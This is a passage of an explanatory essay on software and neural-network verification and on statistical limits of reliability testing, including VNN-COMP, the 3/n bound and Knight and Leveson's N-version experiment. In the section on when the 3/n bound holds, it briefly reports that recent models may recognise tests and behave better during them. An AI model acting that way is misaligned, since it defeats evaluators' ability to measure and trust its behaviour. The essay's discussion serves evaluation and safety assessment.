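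Both hypotheses are false. In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each published an algorithm that solves 3-SAT in 2<sup>o(n)</sup> steps, where o(n) is a quantity that becomes negligible compared with n as n grows. According to Anthropic's *A 2<sup>o(n)</sup> Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal Claude model found the core of its algorithm on October 16 with no human input. Both companies also produced machine-checked proofs in Lean. *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) reports that Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass posted an elementary 18-page proof a month later.

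The computer scientist Lance Fortnow described the consequences in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity. Researchers had used ETH and SETH to argue that many other problems are hard. For example, a clique is a group of points in a network that are all connected to one another. If ETH were true, finding the largest clique among n points would take time exponential in n, and no algorithm could find a clique of k points much faster than by checking every group of k. If SETH were true, no algorithm could find two perpendicular vectors in a list of n, in sufficiently many dimensions, much faster than by comparing every pair. These conclusions may still be true, but they now need a different argument.

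The NP-completeness of 3-SAT does not depend on ETH. The proof translates every problem with quickly checkable solutions into a 3-SAT formula that is at most polynomially larger. P versus NP is still open. The new algorithm does not speed up every NP-complete problem, because the translation can add many variables. Suppose it turns a route-planning problem with n cities into a formula with n² variables. An algorithm that solved formulas with N variables in 2<sup>N/10</sup> steps would then take 2<sup>n²/10</sup> steps, which is more than 2<sup>n</sup> when there are more than ten cities. Fortnow notes that the best algorithms for the travelling salesman problem still take roughly 2<sup>n</sup> steps.

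The new algorithm is also useless in practice. OpenAI's bound on its running time is 2<sup>O(n log log n / √log n)</sup>, apart from a polynomial factor. If the constant hidden in the O were 1 and the logarithms were to base 2, the exponent would equal n for a formula with 65,536 variables, so there would be no saving. The exponent would fall to n/2 only at 2<sup>256</sup> variables, or about 10<sup>77</sup>. In fact the threshold is far higher. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, using the parameters in OpenAI's paper, that the version with the best bound tries every assignment unless the input has at least 2<sup>131,071</sup> variables and clauses, which is far more than any computer can store. Fortnow predicted in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that no version of the algorithm would ever beat CDCL on practical problems, although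 CDCL takes exponential time on some formulas.

### From logic to neural networks

Many neural networks are built from rectified linear units, or ReLUs. A ReLU returns its input if the input is positive and returns 0 otherwise, which mathematicians write as relu(z) = max(0, z). Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether any input in a given range makes such a network produce a forbidden output. Their proof turns a 3-SAT formula into a network. One version of the construction has four steps:

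1. Represent each variable of the formula by an input xᵢ between 0 and 1, where 1 means true and 0 means false. "Not xᵢ" becomes 1 − xᵢ.
2. Represent each clause by a ReLU that returns 1 if the clause fails and 0 if it holds. For "x₁ or not x₂ or x₃", this is relu(1 − x₁ − (1 − x₂) − x₃), which simplifies to relu(x₂ − x₁ − x₃). It returns 1 when x₁ and x₃ are 0 and x₂ is 1, and returns 0 for the other seven combinations. Add the results for all the clauses and call the total V.
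3. Rule out inputs such as ½, which are neither true nor false. The expression xᵢ − relu(2xᵢ − 1) is 0 when xᵢ is 0 or 1 and positive everywhere in between. Add these expressions for all the inputs and call the total F.
4. Ask whether any input makes V and F both 0. Such an input exists exactly when the formula has a satisfying assignment.

A fast method for verifying every ReLU network would therefore also solve 3-SAT quickly. Verification is also no harder than NP-complete problems. Confirming that a violation exists only requires knowing which ReLUs are active, meaning they have positive inputs. Once those are fixed, the network is a linear function, and standard methods can find a violating input in polynomial time.

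The construction uses one ReLU for each clause and two for each variable, because a second one has to carry xᵢ itself through the layer. If ETH had been true, this would have implied that worst-case verification time grows exponentially with the number of ReLUs. That conclusion is now unsupported, but the NP-completeness proof still holds because it doesn't depend on ETH.

Competition organisers now use networks like these to test verifiers. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe a set of 100 networks made from random formulas, half of them satisfiable, with 2 to 100 variables. Verifiers can have bugs like any other software, and these networks can reveal them because the organisers know the right answers in advance. Networks trained on data don't normally encode such formulas, so the 2017 proof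 does not show that a typical trained network is hard to verify.

### Bounds and case splitting

Modern verifiers begin by calculating limits on the output of each part of a network. A small example is the network y = relu(x) − relu(x − 1), with x between 0 and 2. When x is at most 1, the second ReLU returns 0 and y equals x. When x is larger, y is x − (x − 1), which equals 1. The true range of y is therefore 0 to 1.

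Interval bound propagation, the method that takes the least computation, computes a lowest and highest value for each ReLU separately. The first lies between 0 and 2 and the second between 0 and 1, so the first minus the second must lie between 0 − 1 = −1 and 2 − 0 = 2. This range is correct but too wide, because it allows the first ReLU to return 2 while the second returns 0, which can't happen when both depend on the same x.

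The verifier can find the exact range of y by splitting the problem according to the sign of x − 1 and keeping each ReLU as an expression in x. If x − 1 is negative, y equals x, which lies between 0 and 1. If it is positive, the two x's cancel and y is 1. Both cases together give a range of 0 to 1. Splitting with intervals alone would not be enough, because in the second case the ReLUs would have the ranges 1 to 2 and 0 to 1, giving an upper bound of 2 for y.

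Sometimes the verifier can avoid splitting into cases by enclosing an undecided ReLU, one whose input may be positive or negative, between two straight lines. Suppose y = x − relu(x − 1), with x between 0 and 2. Then relu(x − 1) is at most x/2 and at least x − 1, so y is at least x − x/2, which is never negative, and at most x − (x − 1), which is 1. With 0 instead of x − 1 as the lower line, the upper limit on y would be 2. Many verifiers therefore adjust the lines automatically to get the tightest limits.

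If x can range from −1 to 2, both ReLUs are undecided and no choice of lines is good enough.

| Method | Limits on y for x from 0 to 2 | Limits on y for x from −1 to 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | −1 to 2 | −1 to 2 |
| Best straight lines | 0 to 1 | −1/3 to 4/3 |
| Straight lines after splitting on the sign of x − 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| True range | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |

To prove that y never exceeds 1.2 on the wider range, a verifier that uses these lines must split the problem into cases. Each further split can double the number of cases. With 50 undecided ReLUs there may be 2<sup>50</sup> cases, about 1.1 quadrillion, and a computer that checked a million per second would need about 36 years. Usually there are far fewer, because the verifier stops splitting a case once the limits for that case are tight enough to prove the property. This procedure is called branch and bound.

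### What verifiers can check now

The standard early test came from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It uses 45 networks, each with 300 ReLUs in six layers. Each network takes five numbers that describe the positions and movements of two aircraft, and scores five possible pieces of advice, such as a strong left turn or "clear of conflict". Katz and colleagues defined ten properties, one of which is that a network must not output "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is directly ahead and approaching.

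The original ACAS Xu checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished. VNN-COMP, an annual competition for verifiers, now allows 116 seconds for each of 186 ACAS Xu checks. Even if a network passes them all, aircraft following its advice might still collide, because each check covers a single piece of advice, not the flight that results from following a series of them. Sasaki et al. report on a separate 2026 competition that examines such sequences, in which a network's output affects its next input.

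Eleven teams submitted verifiers to VNN-COMP in 2026. The competition had 3,618 varied tasks on 553 networks.

| Network | Parameters | What the verifier must establish | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | The advice obeys a rule throughout a range of encounters | 116 seconds per task |
| Classifier for chatbot requests | 4,000 | Every point in a box around a sentence's variants gets the same label | 20 seconds per task |
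| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | Changing every pixel by up to 1/255 of its range does not change the label | 100 seconds per task |
| VGGNet-16, an image classifier | 138 million | Changes to between one pixel and all of them do not change the label | 6 hours for 18 tasks |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. If only one pixel of an image can change, the inputs to most of a large network's ReLUs may keep the same sign, which leaves few cases to check separately. One set of verification tasks includes networks with up to 67 million parameters but only two inputs. A network with far fewer parameters can be harder to verify if thousands of its inputs can change at once.

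The proof for the chatbot classifier covers only a small network, not the language model that supplies its input. The language model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, which the benchmark reduces to 30, and the small network then sorts the sentences into two classes, for example according to whether they ask for medical advice. The box is the smallest one that contains all the rewordings of a sentence that the researchers generated, so other rewordings may fall outside it.

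Most of the image tasks check robustness, meaning that small changes to a particular image do not change the network's answer. Konstantin Kaulen, who contributed one of the 2026 benchmarks, had measured how often a leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, could prove or disprove this property for networks trained to be easy to verify. The verifier had up to 1,000 seconds for each of 60,000 tasks and ran out of time on 2,994 of them, or 5%. The results for two networks that classify small colour photographs, with changes of up to 2/255 in each pixel, show why these timeouts matter.

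| | Standard network | Wider network |
|---|---|---|
| Images classified correctly | 83.54% | 85.37% |
| Classified correctly and proved robust | 66.04% | 60.28% |
| Verifier ran out of time | 6.58% | 14.33% |
| Classified correctly, but a small change alters the answer | about 10.9% | about 10.8% |

The last row is the first row minus the second and third. The proportion of images proved robust is about six percentage points lower for the wider network. Almost all of this gap comes from tasks the verifier did not finish, since it found nearly the same proportion of fragile images for both networks. If every unfinished task would have ended in a proof, the wider network would be the more robust of the two.

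α,β-CROWN took first place in the 2026 competition. Vibecheck, in second place, is itself AI-written code. Its developers at Stony Brook University produced it in two months with Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code. The competition discourages careless verifiers by awarding 10 points for a right answer and taking away 150 for a wrong one. It also includes tasks with deliberately hidden counterexamples, since a verifier that wrongly declares a network safe might otherwise escape notice. A high place in the competition is good evidence that a verifier works, but it comes from testing, so it does not prove the verifier sound.

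### Exact arithmetic and computer arithmetic

Most proofs about neural networks assume exact arithmetic on real numbers, but computers use floating-point numbers, which keep a limited number of digits and round off the rest. The common 32-bit format cannot represent 16,777,217, so adding 1 to 16,777,216 gives 16,777,216. A verifier that assumes exact arithmetic could prove that a network computing relu((x + 16,777,216) − 16,777,216) returns 1 for x = 1, but a computer that uses 32-bit numbers and evaluates the inner brackets first returns 0.

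If the computer subtracted the two large numbers first, it would return 1. The result of a long sum can therefore depend on the order of the additions, which varies between processors and software versions. These differences are usually too small to invalidate a proof with a comfortable margin, but they may invalidate one that only just succeeds. Jia and Rinard (2021), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, found altered images that fooled networks a verifier had certified as robust to such changes.

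The competition organisers had trouble with rounding too. In earlier years they accepted a counterexample if it violated the specification's limits by no more than a small tolerance, so one verifier could prove a property, another could submit a counterexample just outside the permitted inputs, and both could be marked correct. From 2026 the input must satisfy the specification exactly, and the organisers run it through a fixed version of the network software. If the output then misses a limit by at most 0.0001, the verifier that found the counterexample keeps its points, but the organisers do not use the counterexample to penalise a verifier that proved the property. Ladner and colleagues concede that the reference run also rounds its results, so borderline cases have no answer that holds on every machine.

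A verifier can instead include rounding in its calculations by widening each limit enough to cover the largest possible error. PyRAT, which took third place, does this when it runs on an ordinary processor. The proof still assumes that the network will run the way the verifier modelled it.

### Transformers and large language models

Language models use the transformer architecture, which is harder to verify than a plain ReLU network. The main difficulty is attention, a step that multiplies pairs of quantities that both depend on the input. Suppose the two quantities are x and 1 − x, with x between 0 and 1. Interval bounds put their product between 0 and 1, although it never exceeds 1/4. Splitting the range also helps less than it does with a ReLU, which is a straight line on each side of a single split. The product stays curved however finely the verifier divides the range, so each division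 tightens the bounds without making them exact.

The vision transformers in the 2026 competition are therefore very small. They have two or three layers, and the designers replaced layer normalisation, a standard component, with one that is easier to verify. They classify about 60% of ordinary test images correctly. To make the tasks difficult, the designers left out images for which they had found a counterexample or a basic method had easily found a proof. Some image-generating networks in the competition also contain transformers and have up to 68 million parameters, but only five of their inputs vary.

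In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) proved lower limits on how often a transformer gives the right answer, rather than proving that it never fails. They trained 151 tiny transformers to pick the largest number from a short list. The simplest proof of a model's accuracy is to run it on every possible list, which gives the exact figure but takes a long time. There are 16,777,216 possible lists of four numbers from 0 to 63, and each number added to the list multiplies that total by 64.

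A shorter proof has to use some knowledge of how the model works. If a model finds the largest number by giving it the most attention, the proof can show that the weights have this effect and then bound how much anything else could affect the result. The study compared 102 ways of constructing such proofs. Shorter proofs tended to guarantee a lower accuracy, but a better understanding of the model's mechanism led to tighter guarantees. The main obstacle was the part of each weight matrix with no evident structure. A proof has to allow for all the small irregularities in that part adding up in the worst possible way, although in the actual model they largely cancel out.

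This obstacle is likely to be much more serious in a large language model. Leading American developers generally do not publish the sizes of their models, but Kimi K2, an open-weight model released by the Chinese company Moonshot AI in 2025, has about one trillion parameters. That is more than 7,000 times as many as VGGNet-16 and about 13 million times as many as the vision transformers in the competition. A language model also writes a reply one token at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. A proof about a 1,000-token reply would therefore have to follow 1,000 passes through the network, and the number of possible inputs would multiply with each pass.

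Faster verifiers may narrow this gap, and developers can train networks to be easier to verify, as Kaulen did. But they would still need a specification to verify against. An image verifier can check that the label does not change, but nobody has written an equally precise requirement for a harmless reply.

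## What testing can establish about failure rates

Testers can work without a complete specification, provided they can recognise a failure. Passed tests rarely prove that a program has no bugs, as Dijkstra argued, but they can show that failures are rare. How low a failure rate they can establish depends mainly on the number of tests.

Suppose a program fails on a fraction p of the inputs it receives in use, and a tester picks inputs at random from the same distribution. Each test passes with probability 1 − p, so n independent tests all pass with probability (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. For small p this is about e<sup>−pn</sup>, which falls to 5% when pn is about 3. A program with a failure rate above 3/n therefore has less than a 5% chance of passing all n tests. Statisticians say that n tests without a failure support a failure rate below 3/n with 95% confidence. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes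 4.6.

By this rule, 3,000 clean tests support a failure rate below one in 1,000, and supporting a rate ten times lower takes ten times as many tests. The 5% is the chance that a program with a higher failure rate would pass, not the chance that a program that has passed has a higher failure rate. The second probability also depends on how good the program was likely to be before testing.

For software that runs continuously, testers count hours of operation instead of individual tests. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) discusses the best-known requirement, that civil airliners have fewer than 10<sup>−9</sup> catastrophic failures per hour. The official rule excluded software faults. The figure is not absurdly strict, because at that rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure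 in 30 years. To support it with 95% confidence, engineers would need three billion hours of operation without a failure, or about 340,000 years.

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a requirement ten times stricter, one failure in 10<sup>9</sup> missions of ten hours each. The average time between failures is then about 10<sup>10</sup> hours. Testers would wait 1.14 million years on average to see one failure if they ran a single copy, or 114 years if they ran 10,000 copies at once. Even these figures are optimistic, because a test that ends at the first failure has a large chance of giving the wrong verdict.

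### Extrapolating from bugs already fixed

Developers have usually seen a program fail and repaired it many times before its final test. A reliability growth model fits a curve to the failure rate after successive repairs and extends the curve to predict the reliability of the latest version.

Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an earlier experiment on six programs. For one program, they fitted the line ln p = 0.2358 − 1.415k, where p is the probability of failure per input and k is the number of bugs removed. Each bug removed divides the fitted probability by about four.

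| Bugs removed | Measured failure probability | Fitted line |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9803 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 0.1068 | 0.075 |
| 3 | 0.0026 | 0.018 |
| 4 | 0.0021 | 0.0044 |
| 5 | 0.0012 | 0.0011 |
| 6 | 0.00077 | 0.00026 |

A system that reads ten inputs per second receives 360,000 in a ten-hour mission. To fail in only one mission in 10<sup>9</sup>, its failure probability per input must be no more than 2.78 × 10<sup>−15</sup>. According to the line, the program reaches that probability after programmers remove 23 bugs. But programmers can't remove a bug this way until it has caused a failure, and the 23rd would cause one only about once in 10<sup>14</sup> inputs. At a tenth of a second per input, they would wait 340,000 years for that bug alone. For the other five programs, the wait for the last bug ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

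So the model cuts the testing time for this program to about a third of 1.14 million years, and only if the line still holds at failure probabilities nearly 300 billion times lower than the last one measured. That is doubtful, because the measured failure probability fell by a factor of only 3.4 between the third repair and the sixth, while the line falls by a factor of 70. At the measured pace, the program would need about 65 more repairs after the sixth, rather than the 17 the line implies.

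Littlewood and Strigini saw a similar slowdown in a military-style command and control system. After 40 failures, the total testing time was 22 times the estimated average time to the next failure, and after 130 failures it was 70 times. Bugs that cause frequent failures tend to appear first, so each later bug takes longer to find and fixing it improves the program less. In some large IBM systems, about a third of the bugs would each have caused a failure only once in 5,000 years of running.

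A repair can also introduce a new bug, possibly a worse one. Littlewood (2000) considers this the most serious objection to using growth models for safety-critical software, whatever the reliability target (*The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*). The cautious approach is to treat a repaired program as a new one and count only failure-free operation since the last repair as evidence.

### How much prior evidence adds

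An assessor may have reasons besides test results to trust a program, such as its developers' record. Bayesian statistics can combine these reasons with the test results. The assessor first assigns a probability to each possible failure rate, then adjusts those probabilities using the results.

Littlewood and Strigini began with an assessor who has no idea how reliable the program is and gives every failure rate λ the same weight. After t₀ clean hours, this assessor's probability that the program will run for another t hours without failing is

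∫₀<sup>∞</sup> e<sup>−λt</sup> · t₀e<sup>−λt₀</sup> dλ = t₀ / (t₀ + t).

When t equals t₀, the probability is one half, so a program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of running for another 1,000 without failing. The same assessor would be 95% sure that the failure rate is below 3/t₀ per hour, which matches the earlier bound.

An assessor who starts with a strong opinion can claim more, but most of the confidence then comes from the opinion, not the testing. In one example, the program must have an even chance of running for a million hours without failure, and testers have seen only 1,000 failure-free hours. One of the prior beliefs that would justify accepting the program already gives it a 46% chance of lasting a million hours, and the test raises this only to 50%.

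A good record doesn't justify such a strong belief either. If a development method has met its target in all n past projects, and the assessor knows nothing else about it, the chance that it will succeed again is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes in ten projects, the chance that the next project will miss the target is one in twelve.

Evidence that a program contains no dangerous bugs at all can be more useful. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2014) proposes combining confidence that a program has no such bugs with a record of running without failure. For example, if assessors are justifiably 90% sure that a program has no dangerous bugs, it has at least a 90% chance of never failing dangerously because of one, however long it runs. The record then reduces the worry about the remaining 10%, since a program that failed often would probably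 have failed already.

These limits apply only to what anyone can demonstrate before a system enters service, so software may still be extremely reliable. Littlewood points out that some systems have proved very reliable in use, and that the service records of recent civil aircraft confirmed earlier claims about their safety.

### Targets that testing can reach

Many requirements are much less strict than 10<sup>−9</sup>. The protection software at a nuclear power station acts only when something goes wrong, so engineers state its target as a probability of failure per demand. To be 99% confident that this probability is below one in 10,000, they need about 46,000 demands without a failure. Littlewood reports that engineers ran a test of this size on Sizewell B's protection software.

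British nuclear guidelines of the early 1990s did not allow designers to assume that safety-critical software was any more reliable than that, so other equipment had to provide the rest of the safety. Sizewell B, for example, backs up its 100,000 lines of protection software with a much simpler hard-wired system. If the software fails once in 10,000 demands and engineers are 99% sure that the backup is perfect, Littlewood calculates that the two fail together at most once in a million demands. This assumes that the software's failures are unrelated to whether the backup has a flaw, which is more plausible than assuming that two separately written programs fail independently.

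Systems that receive few inputs are also easier to test. Butler and Finelli calculated how long testers would wait to see a failure that occurs once in 10<sup>9</sup> ten-hour missions, if each test took a tenth of a second. If the system receives ten inputs per second in real use, the wait is again 1.14 million years. With one input an hour it is 32 years, and with one a day about 16 months. They doubted that this would help much in practice, because flight control needs at least ten inputs per second, and systems that receive inputs less often usually do more computation for each one, so each test takes longer.

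Computing has since become far cheaper. A million simulated copies could run for a total of 10<sup>10</sup> hours in about 14 months. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) looked back on their earlier work. They agreed that much longer tests had become feasible, and denied ever setting a fixed numerical limit on what testing could show. Doubts about the test equipment and the program that judges the results now often limit what testing can show.

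Judging can also take most of the computing time. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* describes tests of a control algorithm that ran at 320 cases per second on each processor core, whereas the algorithm could process about a million per second without the judging program. Even at the slower speed, 32 cores could try all 134 million combinations of three 8-bit numbers and three on-off settings within a day.

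### Clean tests of AI models

Developers can run many copies of an AI model at once, so they can test it far more often than engineers could test an aircraft. But a popular model is also used far more often. Three million tests without a failure support a failure rate below one in a million. At that rate, a service with a billion requests a day could still fail 1,000 times a day. Its developer would need three billion tests without a failure to support a rate below one failure a day.

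Small tests are enough for modest targets. *CORE-RL* (2026) calculates that 45 clean runs of a simulated robot support a failure rate below 5% with 90% confidence. Public safety tests for language models are only somewhat larger. According to *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026), a model that produces no harmful output on a set of 520 prompts could still produce it on up to 0.57% of such prompts (about one in 174), at 95% confidence. If the true rate were one in 1,000, the model would have a 73% chance of completing a set of 313 prompts with no harmful output.

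A test that finds no failures also cannot distinguish a model that never fails from one that fails slightly less often than the upper bound. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that when testers find no harmful outputs, the standard statistical method gives a lower limit of zero for the rate of harmful outputs.

Developers can get more out of each test by measuring how close the model came to failing. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated the probability that each query would produce a given bad behaviour, such as help with making dangerous chemicals. The highest probabilities they found rose predictably with the number of queries, and they used this trend to forecast behaviour for up to 1,000 times as many queries as they had tested. At that range, three million tests would give a forecast for three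 billion requests, or three days of the service described above. This is a far shorter extrapolation than Butler and Finelli's line required, and the researchers could check it. But it relies on the trend continuing, so it doesn't provide the same guarantee as the 3/n bound.

On some simple tasks, current models fail often enough for a small test to measure the rate. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) gave 18 models 544 prompts that most people would find easy, such as counting how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The prompts came in groups of four closely related tasks. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single try, but they averaged 86% when they had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and related prompts. Occasional errors would account for most of the drop, since a model with a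 3% chance of failing each of four independent tries has an 11% chance of failing at least one.

These scores do not measure how often the models fail in ordinary use. Kelly and colleagues built each group from a prompt that at least one of five models had got wrong in four tries, so the exam is harder than a random sample of simple requests would be.

### When the 3/n bound holds

The bound holds only if the tests are independent, their inputs follow the same distribution as in real use, every failure is detected, and the system stays the same. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, warn that engineers often apply the formula to a large number of operating hours without checking such conditions. All four are difficult to meet with an AI model.

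Tests are not independent if they tend to pass or fail together. Suppose a tester writes 100 prompts and has a computer reword each one until there are 3,000. If all the versions of a prompt have the same outcome, the 3,000 clean results count as only 100, and the bound on the failure rate is 3% instead of 0.1%. Information left over from earlier runs causes a similar problem. Ladkin and Littlewood allow for it by treating everything a program receives between one restart and the next as a single input. By this reasoning, a day's work by an AI agent that keeps notes counts as one test, however many actions the agent takes.

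A language model's output is also usually partly random, so the same prompt can succeed once and fail the next time. The bound still holds if each test uses a freshly drawn prompt, since p then covers the randomness in both the prompt and the output. But a single pass is weak evidence about a particular prompt. With Llama 3.1 8B, a small and now old model, *The Instability of Safety* (2025) found that one response per prompt gave the same verdict as the majority of 20 responses only 92.5% of the time.

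The requirement that test inputs match real use extends to rare combinations of inputs. Ladkin and Littlewood give the example of software that stops doing its normal job when a rare combination of inputs switches it into maintenance mode. If that combination never occurred in the operating records, even a very long failure-free history would not reveal the danger to a new customer whose equipment occasionally produces it. The software's surroundings can matter too. In another case, developers assured assessors that their software did not depend on GPS signals, but it soon stopped working properly after the assessors switched on a GPS jammer.

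Even a small mismatch between tests and real use can make the 3/n bound far too low. If one real request in 10,000 is of a kind that the tests never include, every such request could fail. The failure rate could then be about one in 10,000 even after three million clean tests, which is 100 times the 3/n bound. Users of AI services keep finding new kinds of request, and some deliberately search for ones that cause failures.

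Recent models often treat inputs as possible tests. This weakens the assumption that test inputs are drawn from the same distribution as inputs in real use, because a model that can distinguish tests from real requests may behave differently in each. If it behaves better during tests, running more tests of the same kind will not reveal the difference.

Errors in judging also loosen the bound. If the judge misses half of all failures at random, the bound doubles to 6/n. If it always misses one kind of failure, no number of tests can provide evidence about that kind. A short program can judge a sorting routine's output perfectly, but no such program exists for medical advice. Researchers often use another AI model as the judge, as *The Instability of Safety* did with a larger version of Llama, but similar models may make the same mistakes.

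Developers also change AI models frequently. They should follow Littlewood's advice about repairs and restart the count after every change to the weights, the standing instructions or the surrounding software. They can easily rerun automated tests, but any prompts they have trained the model to pass are no longer a fair sample. To support a claimed failure rate below one in a million for each monthly release, a developer would need three million new prompts every month.

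Real use supplies new inputs in exactly the right mixture. If a service handles a billion requests a day, three days without a failure are enough to support a failure rate below one in a billion. But to know that none had failed, the developer would have to be able to detect a single failure among three billion replies.

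## Experiments on the errors of programmers and coding models

Testing can rarely establish that a single program has a very low failure rate, so some engineers run several programs at once. In N-version programming, separate teams each write a program to the same specification, and the system uses the answer most of the programs give. If three programs each failed independently on one input in 1,000, at least two would fail together on only about three inputs in a million. Butler and Finelli (1991) pointed out in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that the extremely low failure rates engineers calculate for such systems depend on this independence.

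Engineers can reasonably assume that machine parts wear out independently, because they can give each part its own power supply and housing. Programs fail because of mistakes rather than wear, and programmers who work separately may still make mistakes that cause their programs to fail on the same input.

### The Knight and Leveson experiment

John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Nine students at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program for a simple anti-missile system. The program checked radar reflections against 15 geometric conditions, such as whether certain points fit inside a circle of a given size, to decide whether to launch an interceptor. The researchers told the students not to discuss the work with one another.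 Each program then had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, so that testing would not remove the same bugs from all of them.

Knight and Leveson ran the 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared their output with that of a reference program, which had already been through several million tests. Each program produced 241 results per input, and one wrong result counted as a failure. The programs were good even by this strict standard. Six never failed, the average was 702 failures, and the worst program failed on 9,656 inputs, just under 1%.

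If the students' programs had failed independently at those rates, two or more would have failed on the same input in about 127 cases, but this happened in 1,255.

| Programs that failed on the same input | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of inputs | 551 | 343 | 242 | 73 | 32 | 12 | 2 |

For the statistical test, let pᵢ be the fraction of inputs on which program i failed. If failures are independent, the probability that no program fails on a given input is P₀ = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p₂₇). The probability that exactly one fails, P₁, is the sum of P₀pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ) over all the programs, which leaves a probability of P = 1 − P₀ − P₁ that two or more fail. The number of shared failures K in n tests should then be close to nP. Its distance from nP, in standard deviations, is

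z = (K − nP) / √(nP(1 − P)).

A z above 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence with 99% confidence. Knight and Leveson obtained 100.51.

Programs from the two universities also failed on the same inputs, so habits learned from the same teachers don't fully explain the shared failures. One Virginia program failed on 323 inputs, and one Irvine program failed on all 323. The Irvine program failed on fewer than one input in 1,000 overall, so chance alone would probably not have produced even one shared failure.

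Some of the student programmers made the same mistakes. A program can check whether three points lie on a straight line by looking at the angle at one of them, which is 0° or 180° if they do. More than one student forgot the 180° case. This made one program fail on 231 inputs and another on 37 of the same inputs. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles. This makes no difference in exact arithmetic, but the cosines of 0° and 0.1° differ by only about 0.0000015, and the programs compared numbers with limited precision, so they could treat different angles as equal.

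Programs that share a mistake do not always fail on the same inputs. The cosine mistake caused between 71 and 206 failures in each of the four programs, but two or more of them failed on the same input only eight times. Different mistakes can also cause programs to fail on the same input, because some inputs are difficult in several ways.

Difficult inputs can make voting among separately written programs much less effective. Suppose each programmer has an even chance of mishandling one input in 1,000, and everyone handles the other 999 correctly. Each program then fails on one input in 2,000. On a difficult input, at least two of three programs are wrong half the time, so a majority vote also fails on one input in 2,000 and gives no improvement, even though nobody copied anyone else's work. If programmers mishandled difficult inputs only one time in ten, voting would reduce failures by a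 factor of about 3.6. If the programs failed independently at the same overall failure rate, the factor would be more than 3,000.

### Criticisms and the authors' reply

The strongest critics were Algirdas Avizienis, who helped introduce N-version programming, and his former students at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA). Knight and Leveson answered them about four years later in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

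The critics argued that a more rigorous development process would have removed most of the bugs and that 200 acceptance tests were too few. Knight and Leveson replied that the students had already tested their programs and that the 200 tests only screened out unsuitable ones. The resulting programs failed on 0.07% of inputs on average. The average was 27% in one UCLA experiment, although Knight and Leveson conceded that its inputs might have been chosen for their difficulty.

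Avizienis also cited a later UCLA experiment with six programs in six languages, in which very few of the bugs were identical. Knight and Leveson answered that the number of identical bugs does not show how often programs fail together, and that the UCLA researchers had not published a test of whether the programs failed independently. They also said that the UCLA specification was 64 pages long and prescribed many of the algorithms, which left the programmers little room to differ. NASA researchers tested 20 programs from four universities for independence in *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*. According to Knight and Leveson, the NASA researchers also rejected independence, and one of them was among the critics.

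Critics also objected that Knight and Leveson counted a voting system as failing whenever most of its programs failed, even though it gives a wrong answer only if most of them give the same wrong answer. Knight and Leveson replied that a system with no majority answer has also failed, because it has not done its job. That is true of a system that must act, but the critics' distinction matters a great deal for one that can safely stop instead.

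The experiment used one problem and student programmers, and none of the programs was much longer than 1,000 lines. It cannot show how strongly failures overlap in other software, and Knight and Leveson did not claim that it could. But it is a clear counterexample to the assumption that separately written programs fail independently, so anyone who calculates a failure rate on that assumption needs evidence for it.

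The reply cites a 1988 study in which Timothy Shimeall and Leveson compared voting with methods of removing bugs on eight versions of a program. They found that extensive testing was unlikely to reveal the bugs that made programs fail together. A likely reason is that people who write tests overlook the same cases as people who write programs.

### What redundancy still achieves

Voting did make the students' programs more reliable. Based on the table of shared failures, three programs chosen at random and combined by majority vote would have failed on about 37 inputs in a million, compared with 702 for a single program, a 19-fold improvement. If their failures had been independent, the three would have failed on about one input in a million.

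Two programs can also be useful without a vote. Airbus used a pair of separately written programs to control the slats and flaps of its A310 airliner. If their outputs differed by more than a set amount, the system disconnected and the crew used backup procedures. Swedish State Railways used a pair for signals around Gothenburg, and any disagreement turned the lights red. This arrangement is dangerous only if both programs make the same mistake at the same time. It works only where there is a safe fallback, which the missile defence system Parnas criticised did not have.

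Before AI, cost was the main obstacle to N-version programming, because writing three versions of a program cost about three times as much as writing one. *Reliability via N-version programming?* (Shape of Code, 2026) notes that people are experimenting with the method again because AI-written programs are cheap.

### The same experiment with coding agents

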